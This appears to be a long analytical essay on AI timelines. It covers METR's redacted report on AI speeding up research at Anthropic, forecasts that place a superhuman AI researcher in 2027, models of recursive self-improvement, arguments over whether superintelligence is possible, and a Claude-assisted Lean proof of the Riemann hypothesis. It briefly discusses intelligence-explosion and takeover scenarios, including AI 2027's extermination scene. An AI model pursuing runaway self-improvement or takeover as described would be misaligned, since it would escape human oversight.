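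Anthropic's later statements moved closer to METR's. Mowshowitz notes that in September Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. The figure in the card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. That month Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the 26% figure is less trustworthy than a count by outsiders would be.

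When METR's report came out, Anthropic was planning to go public later in November, which gave it a reason to exaggerate its progress. But its public August report gave a lower impression of that progress than its private one, the opposite of what we would expect from that motive. The higher estimate came from METR, which had no shares to sell.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace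 "in the coming weeks".

Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Readers who trust METR have good reason to believe that Anthropic has sped up, but the public evidence for this is little more than the chart of test scores.

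Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report, and the company declined. His letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asked again for a confidential copy within a week. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the evidence but doesn't justify withholding it from a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. A confidential copy would at least let someone outside METR and Anthropic judge whether the evidence supports the 80% figure.

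### How the AI Futures Project got from METR's report to 2027

Five days after METR published its report, the AI Futures Project used it to bring its own forecasts forward. Lifland and colleagues now predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, a company has one when it would rather do research with AI and no humans than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They wrote the update quickly because they thought it was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

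They start from a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone. This figure follows from attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, since a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the speed-up would be 1.45. If the figure for all developers is the right one and AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, it would be 1.32. The starting point of the update therefore depends on METR's least certain number and on which models belong in the comparison.

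The team stresses that speeding up all AI progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Part of AI progress comes from adding chips, which better research does not speed up, so research has to speed up by more than 1.7 times for overall progress to reach that rate. Under the rule in *AI 2027*, half of progress comes from algorithms and half from compute, so algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast as normal, because the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7.

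Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts Anthropic five months ahead of the story, but the size of the lead depends on how one converts METR's figure into the story's terms. By the simple rule, Anthropic would be roughly on schedule, which would still be remarkable for a scenario that its critics called fiction. The story's multiplier for algorithms is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, and a multiplier of 2.4 in the autumn of 2026 fits between them.

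The team then used several methods to predict when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive. The table gives each result and what looks like the method's weakest assumption.

| Method | Predicted arrival | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Scores on checkable tasks show how fast judgement is improving |
| Extend employees' reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 | People can estimate their own speed-up |
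| Extend Anthropic's automation figures | Late 2027 | The last tasks to automate are no harder than the trend suggests |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each extra point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 | A pattern from about one year will continue |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 | Better software can sustain an explosion without more chips |
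| AI Futures Model, limited to simulations that match the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 | The model remains reliable in cases it considered unlikely |

The straight-line projection of research taste leaves out any further speed-up from automation, so its 2027 date doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. That makes it more persuasive than its simplicity suggests. But nobody has measured research taste directly. It is inferred from general progress, and METR has warned that its own measure of general progress is weighted towards work that a program can check.

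The forecasters concede that the self-reports may be too optimistic. They also think an exponential curve may be too cautious, because it leaves out how automation would speed up later growth. These errors would push the date in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Projections from the automation figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. The share of work led by Claude rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. At that rate, it would reach 100% around February 2028. But new technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. A standard S-curve through the same two points reaches 95% around March 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes a projection between these two, with Claude leading the research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation by the end of the year. Two measurements aren't enough to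 determine which curve is right, or how long it takes to get from leading a task under supervision to not needing a supervisor.

The index-based method takes the extra speed-up that each new point brings and projects that it will keep growing. It gives two dates because the team made two assumptions about the past. If employees' reports about earlier models are accurate, the date is December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, all the growth must have happened since then, so it is steeper and the date moves up to July.

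Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if improvements in software alone can keep accelerating, which critics doubt. Because the model assumes this acceleration, it is not separate evidence that an explosion will happen.

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model. The team ran the model with its existing inputs, discarded every simulation that did not match METR's speed-up, and examined the rest. This is a normal way to update a model, but it works best when many simulations match. Even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 below 4%. The remaining simulations reached 1.7 through unusual combinations of inputs, which may have little to do with what happened at Anthropic.

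In the typical surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the AI-written papers that reviewers firmly rejected, or with METR's finding that none of the AI-designed tests was useful. If AI reached a speed-up of 1.7 with poor taste, mainly by speeding up coding, it has further to go than the model assumes. The team got later dates when it also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

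The six methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but most of them rely on the same year of data from one company, so an error in that data would move several dates at once. The methods do show that many different calculations lead to 2027 or 2028 if Anthropic's recent pace is real and extends to research judgement, but they can't show that it extends to research judgement.

### Can the loop keep itself going?

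METR had not expected a large acceleration, because research gets harder as it goes on and depends on growing computing power. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR now thinks the acceleration has happened, and the remaining question is whether it will feed on itself. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether the feedback could be strong enough for that in a July 2026 METR note on the economics of recursive self-improvement.

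A simplified version shows what it would take. Suppose that every doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of research, but that each doubling takes more research than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones depend on how quickly research gets harder:

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
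| 1.5 times as much | 4 months | 3 years |
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 5 years |
| 2.5 times as much | 29 months | 8 years |

The first row shows an intelligence explosion, in which AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of research and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In the last row, progress slows even though researchers have better AI every year and each generation helps build the next.

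A shortage of chips can turn the first row into something like the last. Suppose doubling AI's ability still doubles the research work it can do, but experiments have to wait for chips, so research as a whole speeds up only 1.41 times. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it now takes about 6% longer instead of 25% less time. The explosion disappears even though the AI is just as capable. More chips could restore it, but making and running them requires new factories and power stations, which take years to build.

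We can't tell from METR's figures which row we are in, because they only compare the pace before October 2025 with the pace since. A company whose pace had doubled once and then held steady could produce the same figures as one whose pace was still rising. More measurements at regular intervals would help distinguish these cases, if each one separated AI's contribution from growth in compute.

METR looked for obstacles and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This counts against critics who assume that the loop must already be close to a limit. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and says it isn't confident in its current one. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't see how close any of the limits might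 be.

A steady doubling of the pace would matter even if no explosion followed. If superintelligence would have taken thirty years at the old rate, it would take fifteen at the new one. But the pace stays doubled only if AI keeps improving fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, as in the middle row of the table. The wait also halves only if the remaining work resembles the work that has sped up. If the remaining work is mostly judgement and judgement has not sped up, Anthropic's doubling takes much less than fifteen years off the forecast.

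## Is superintelligence possible, and is it well defined?

Faster research brings superintelligence closer only if it is possible. Some critics think the word has no clear meaning, and others think the mathematics of learning or the physics of chips makes superintelligence impossible to build. If either group is right, the forecasts are fiction, not just premature. A third group doubts only that language models, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT, can become superintelligent. In that case, superintelligence would require a different method, and nobody knows how long that would take to develop.

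### Is intelligence a single quantity?

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker, who had been sceptical of AI catastrophes since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, declined and replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He first argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a line that runs from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI, and then a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it also needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment.

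ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints an earlier passage in which he makes a similar point, defining intelligence relative to goals and the knowledge needed to reach them. On this view, asking how intelligent a machine is without specifying a goal is like asking how useful a tool is without specifying the job.

Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if someone can find an obscure sense in which the word doesn't fit. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and some later model to pass humans. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions (a snake is long but not tall). It may be unclear whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

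Pinker's argument is weakest when one system is better than another at everything. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in medicine, and another scores 60 and 70. Which is more intelligent depends on how much each subject counts. But a system that scores 95 in both beats them however we weight the subjects. *AI 2027* defines superintelligence as being much better than the best human at every cognitive task, so the definition needs no single scale. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a parody of Ayn Rand, the writer Hollis Robbins asks "Smarter at what?", and under this definition the answer is "at everything".

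Pinker's argument works better against extrapolation. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that intelligence can't grow exponentially if minds can't be ranked on a single scale. Forecasters extrapolate an average of many test scores, but a machine is superintelligent only once it surpasses the best humans in every ability. If most of its abilities pass that level in 2028 and the last one does in 2045, the average will look superhuman for most of the 17 years before the machine is superintelligent.

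Alexander accepts that AI's abilities are uneven, but argues that the weak ones will also pass human level if AI keeps improving. He also argues that abilities tend to rise together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

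That is good evidence that existing models improve broadly, but weaker evidence that they share one underlying ability. Newer models usually have more computing power and more training data of every kind, which would raise all their scores at once, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age. The other 20% corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.45 times the overall spread of scores (√0.2 ≈ 0.45). If the deviations follow a bell curve, roughly one score in 45 falls below the general trend by at least 0.9 times the overall spread. Someone who needs a machine to excel at hundreds of tasks should expect it to fall that far short on a few of them. The studies also cover only abilities for which someone has written a test.

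Pinker's point about knowledge is correct, but it also applies to people. No mind can deduce the result of a drug trial that nobody has run. A machine could still design better trials than any human and learn more from the same results, which is all the definition requires. The need for experiments mainly limits speed. If patients must take a drug for five years before its effects show, faster thinking won't shorten the five years. AI research is less limited by this because its experiments run on computers, and pure mathematics needs no observation.

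Neither man has changed his view much on the central question. Pinker (2026) returned to it in November at far greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the scene in *AI 2027* where the machine exterminates humanity. According to Robbins, Pinker again describes intelligence as a mechanism, not an elixir. The exchange produced a usable definition of superintelligence, but no reason to expect AI to gain every ability at about the same time.

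### The premises of an intelligence explosion

The programmer Ceglowski began his 2016 talk on Idle Words by describing how physicists preparing the first atomic bomb test in 1945 wondered whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts, and the heat might make more nitrogen fuse. The physicists understood the laws behind this reaction well enough to calculate that it would not sustain itself. Nobody has laws like that for intelligence, so neither forecasters nor critics can calculate whether AI research will set off a runaway reaction.

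He then listed six premises behind Nick Bostrom's argument for an intelligence explosion. Some concern whether a superhuman mind is possible, and others concern how quickly it would arrive.

| Premise | What it claims | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | Thinking minds exist | Possibility |
| No quantum shenanigans | The brain is ordinary matter, which electronics could in principle imitate | Possibility |
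| Many possible minds | No law of physics caps intelligence at the human level | Possibility |
| Plenty of room at the top | Computers can still become smaller and faster by several orders of magnitude | Possibility and speed |
| Computer-like time scales | An AI could redesign itself, and move into the new design, at electronic speed | Speed |
| Recursive self-improvement | An AI will want to improve itself, whatever its other goals | Speed |

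Ceglowski grants much of this. He thinks most people will easily accept that the brain is ordinary matter. To explain the third premise, he points out that evolution produced the cheetah but could never have produced a motorcycle without first producing humans to build it. Minds much smarter than ours may likewise be possible even if evolution could not produce them directly. He says nobody knows whether the smartest possible mind would be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart.

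He objects that intelligence is too poorly defined for anyone to know whether it can be maximised. Several of his other objections concern speed. He argues that a neurosurgeon can't keep improving her skill by finding the part of her brain that is good at neurosurgery and operating on it. Human minds need years of contact with the world and other people to develop, and a clever machine might be too lazy to improve itself. He adds that the AI that worked in 2016 came from feeding huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, and that a program could not make such a network smarter by adjusting one part of it. He also thinks that much of what we call intelligence belongs to whole societies rather than single minds, and that even a very clever creature may fail to get what it wants.

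These objections work well against a lone program that rewrites itself overnight. They are weaker against the feedback loop that METR studied at Anthropic, in which people use one model to help build the next. No model has to operate on itself, and the employees supply the ambition. A model's "childhood" takes months of training, but the company can then run as many copies of the trained model as its chips allow. The objection about society holds up better, because any number of copies still depend on chip factories, power stations and other people's experiments, which don't work at electronic speed.

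### A proof that learning is intractable

The strongest claim about limits comes from cognitive science. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that nobody can produce human-like cognition by machine learning in any practical amount of time. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Give an imaginary engineer ideal conditions, with perfect examples of how people behave in many situations and any learning method she likes.
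2. Ask her to find a program of limited size that behaves acceptably in new situations. It need not be perfect, only better than guessing by more than a negligible margin.
3. Show that a fast method that always found such a program could also solve a problem known to be NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems.

Having "no fast method" can mean that the work doubles with each detail added to a situation. A situation with 300 details would then take about 2³⁰⁰ steps, or 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster chips would barely help, since a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more details in the same time.

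The paper accepts that cognition may be a form of computation and doesn't claim that thinking machines are impossible in principle. It argues that no one can find the right computation by training on data, and concludes that systems built in the near future will be at best "decoys".

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He argues that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. The theorem concerns a method that must cope with any pattern the data might contain, however arbitrary, but human behaviour may be far more regular. Similarly, finding the shortest route through hundreds of stops is NP-hard in general, but delivery companies still plan good routes because real maps are orderly and a nearly shortest route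 is good enough.

Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like" and an account of each learning system's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, but neither is available.

The low bar in the second step also counts against applying the theorem to real training. Language models predict what people will write far better than chance, across a wide range of subjects. Writing is only part of human behaviour, but this success is hard to explain if human behaviour is as patternless as the worst case in the proof. A superintelligence need not be human-like either, since a machine could outdo every mathematician without sharing their mistakes or habits.

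### The limits of chips

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods that let large models run on less hardware, makes a more practical argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He complains that discussions of AI overlook the fact that every calculation happens in a physical device. Data must travel from memory to the processor, and smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient without improving data transfer much. He thinks graphics chips stopped making large general gains in performance for their cost around 2018 and have since relied on improvements that engineers can make only once.

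One of these is to store numbers less precisely. Going from 16 bits per number to 8, and then to 4, lets a chip handle more numbers at a time. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, which can't be halved again. Each equal step in AI's ability also takes several times as much computing power as the last. Once chips stop improving, companies can get that increase only by buying more of them. In December 2025 Dettmers estimated that this kind of scaling had perhaps one or two years left.

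Dan Fu, who studies the efficiency of AI systems at the University of California, San Diego, responded that month with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He agrees that physical limits exist but argues that AI is well short of them. Training runs leave much of their chips' capacity unused, and the models then in use had been trained on an older generation of hardware. Larger groups of newer chips, used more efficiently, could therefore provide far more computing power even if chip design stopped improving.

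Dettmers's case assumes that the remaining growth in computing power won't be enough and that better algorithms can't make up the difference. If algorithms halve the cost of training a given model every year, then after five years a company with the same budget and chips can train a model that would cost 32 times that budget today. Dettmers doubts that algorithms will improve that fast, because he considers the transformer, the design behind most language models, close to the best that the hardware allows. He may be right about the transformer, but it is hard to know whether untried designs could do better. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking on very little power is physically possible, though engineers may take decades to learn how to achieve it.

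His argument therefore supports a slowdown better than it supports the claim in his title. METR's tentative finding that Anthropic faces no significant bottleneck for a year favors Fu's position in the short run.

### What are language models supposed to lack?

Newport makes a narrower claim, that the companies are "many, many key technical innovations away" from superintelligence and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He adds that much of the best AI, including systems that play games, model proteins and drive cars, has little to do with language models. He does not list the missing innovations, so it is hard to tell whether any have arrived.

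Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has argued for years that text teaches a machine too little about the physical world, and that a capable AI needs a "world model", an internal simulation that lets it predict what its actions will do. In a dialogue with Manyika, he discusses the limits of the mainstream approach and what might replace it (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

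In talks in 2023 he added a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With one such error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right. At 10,000 tokens the chance is about 1 in 22,000. If this describes language models correctly, they should almost never get a very long argument right. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never notices and corrects one. These assumptions were severely tested in mathematics in autumn 2026.

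### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the zeta function. The function begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at infinitely many points. Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros, except some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Computers can check zeros one at a time, but they can't prove the hypothesis this way because there are infinitely many to check.

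In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to try. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. TechSpot reports that human help was largely encouragement, such as telling the model to "believe in itself". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have found one. The magazine still judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution.

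In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. On the same day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results about fluids pushed by an outside force. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, in October OpenAI posted hundreds of solutions to open problems, many of which will take time to confirm.

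On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He did not publish a readable version, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Mathlib is a public library of mathematics written in Lean. Its contributors and Lean's checked four things:

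1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two comparison programs confirmed that his theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly, so he had not proved something easier by accident.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

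This was a joint statement from closely linked communities, so the independence comes mainly from the variety of checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in all the others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also published his own checks. He found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, an important family of functions, but not every version that mathematicians have proposed.

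On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. The listing is not evidence that anyone has found an error, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof has passed every reported check, but people do not yet understand it.

### Who did what?

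Alpöge chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of linked transformations, and Claude determined how many were needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end, where it "far outpaced me". He admits he is not yet an expert in those parts, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

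Lean can confirm the theorem but not this account of the collaboration. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he released the proof while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that he has not described the work in a way that would let others repeat it with the public version of Claude. Still, his admission that he doesn't understand the best part of his most famous result is fairly persuasive, because a mathematician has little reason to say that unless it is true. The August result also makes his account more plausible, because Claude found a new idea then with hardly any mathematical guidance.

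### From number theory to everything else

The proof shows that LeCun's formula is not a general barrier. Suppose each of the 17 million lines had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, and nobody could detect or repair one. The chance that the whole proof held would be about 4 in 100 million. It held because Lean rejects bad steps and the author, human or machine, can try again, so errors need not accumulate. LeCun's argument still applies to work where nothing catches errors.

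The proof's implications for Newport's claim are less clear. He could reply that Claude is more than a bigger language model, since companies also train their models with reinforcement learning and Claude had a proof checker. If those count as key innovations, some of what he considered missing has already arrived, and more may follow. If they don't, present methods have helped solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. In either case, the need for "many, many" innovations seems a weaker reason to expect a long wait, although neither case shows that few innovations remain.

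The proof doesn't answer LeCun's complaint about the physical world, because number theory doesn't require any knowledge of it. Pinker can also accept the proof without changing his theory. He describes a mechanism that is superb at mathematics and poor at other things, and the limit he places on knowledge matters least in mathematics. But he concedes in his open letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become, as IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports.

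The result still matters even though a computer could check it. A checker can reject a faulty step, but it doesn't show which of the many valid steps lead towards the theorem. A proof with 50 turning points and ten reasonable directions at each has 10⁵⁰ possible routes, too many for any computer to try. Alpöge and Claude needed good judgement about which directions were promising. It is unclear whether a model can also acquire that kind of judgement in areas such as elections or company mergers, where it can't check thousands of practice attempts.

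The boundary between these fields can move. Mathematicians used to rely on human referees to decide whether a long proof was right. A machine could do it here only because people had spent years building Lean and translating mathematics into it. Other subjects may allow something similar, especially where people can state exactly what counts as success. In AI research, people can do this only partly. A program can measure whether a new model scores higher on a test, but someone still has to decide whether the test measures anything worth having, and METR found that AI was still weak at designing such tests.

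## Whose predictions have come true so far?

None of these arguments rules out superintelligence, so the dispute is about when it might arrive. Both sides have been predicting dates for long enough that we can check some of them. Marcus thinks AI's "immense history of broken promises" should by itself have made the *AI 2027* team more careful, and he calls it inexcusable that people who call themselves forecasters ignored it.

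### Dates that came and went

The promises go back to the founders of the field. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.

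Marcus adds the 2012 prediction that driverless cars would be available to everyone by 2017. In 2025, he wrote that about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities had them. He also cites Duplex, a Google system for handling tasks by phone. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted it when Google announced it in 2018, and seven years later it still hadn't fully arrived.

Some of these technologies did arrive, but later than predicted. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. Hinton was wrong partly because radiologists do much more than read scans.

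In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala started with 257 predictions about AI and studied the 95 that gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' dates looked no different from other people's, which critics took as a sign that expertise was useless here. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later found that the comparison with experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column as marking experts when it recorded something else, and both agreed that this was a mistake. The error doesn't affect the cluster of dates around 20 years, but the sample has another weakness. It includes only published predictions that the collectors happened to find, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date.

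A long run of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. If someone announced every year from 1956 onwards that human-level AI would arrive within 20 years, and it arrived in 2030, the first 54 announcements would be wrong and the last 20 would be right. In 2026, every announcement old enough to check would have failed, even though that year's announcement would be correct.

A better test is whether the predicted date keeps moving away as time passes. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 at the start of 2025. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 in April 2025. Between 2021 and 2025, someone who always answered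 "twenty years" would have moved from 2041 to 2045, while Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier. Some of the oldest figures are reconstructed from looser statements, and the forecasts could still be wrong, but the predicted dates have clearly not stayed 20 years away.

A few people have hardly changed their predictions. Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it even odds by 2028 since 2001. Both reasoned from the computing power of the brain. So did Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted it for 2010 and in 1999 changed his date to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this method's record surprisingly good, but that is premature because one of the three original dates was wrong and the other two haven't arrived yet.

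### Forecasts that were too slow

Cautious forecasters have also made serious mistakes. Williams (2026), who himself doubts that superintelligence is imminent, gives an example in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025.

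The forecast came from a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people who are good at forecasting the near future have views of the distant future that differ from those of other forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

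A single miss on an event that forecasters gave a 2.3% chance could be bad luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave a 2.3% chance to each of 38 unrelated events, there would be a 59% chance that at least one happened, and a critic could quote that one. Across the 38 actual questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

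But other forecasts also underestimated AI progress, which makes luck a less likely explanation. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said recent test results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating AI's progress.

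Ajeya Cotra has underestimated the pace of AI progress more than once. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and from this derived a median date of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. She was close on spending and the price of computing power, but she expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by less than 4 and the second by 243. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements.

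In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By 5 March, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's February estimate was very uncertain, and it may never be possible to check her new guess properly, but within seven weeks she had come to expect faster progress.

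In December 2024, Cotra answered a public survey of forecasts for 2025. According to her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she somewhat overestimated test scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. The other respondents made similar errors. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

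These survey questions are fairer evidence than driverless cars or the Olympiad, because the organisers chose them before anyone knew the answers. They also offer the sceptics some support. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later. Forecasters as a whole predicted scores that were too high, so the cautious ones were probably closer. Epoch AI doesn't think this is a reason for the whole group to change its views much. Someone can also expect test scores to rise quickly while doubting that they are a good measure of how well AI does real work.

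### Marcus and *AI 2027* on the same events

We can now compare some of the claims that Marcus and the *AI 2027* team made in 2025. The table uses the team's own grading in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and its later updates.

| Who | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Only a small chance of reliable agents that truly advance AI research by the end of 2025 | AI helped a lot with coding, but much less with other parts of research |
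| Marcus | Agents like the fictional Agent-1 will most likely stay in a demonstration phase "for years" | Claude Code, an agent for programmers, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | Revenue of $18 billion a year for the leading company | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | A company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI, in October 2025 |
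| *AI 2027* | The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| *AI 2027* | China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

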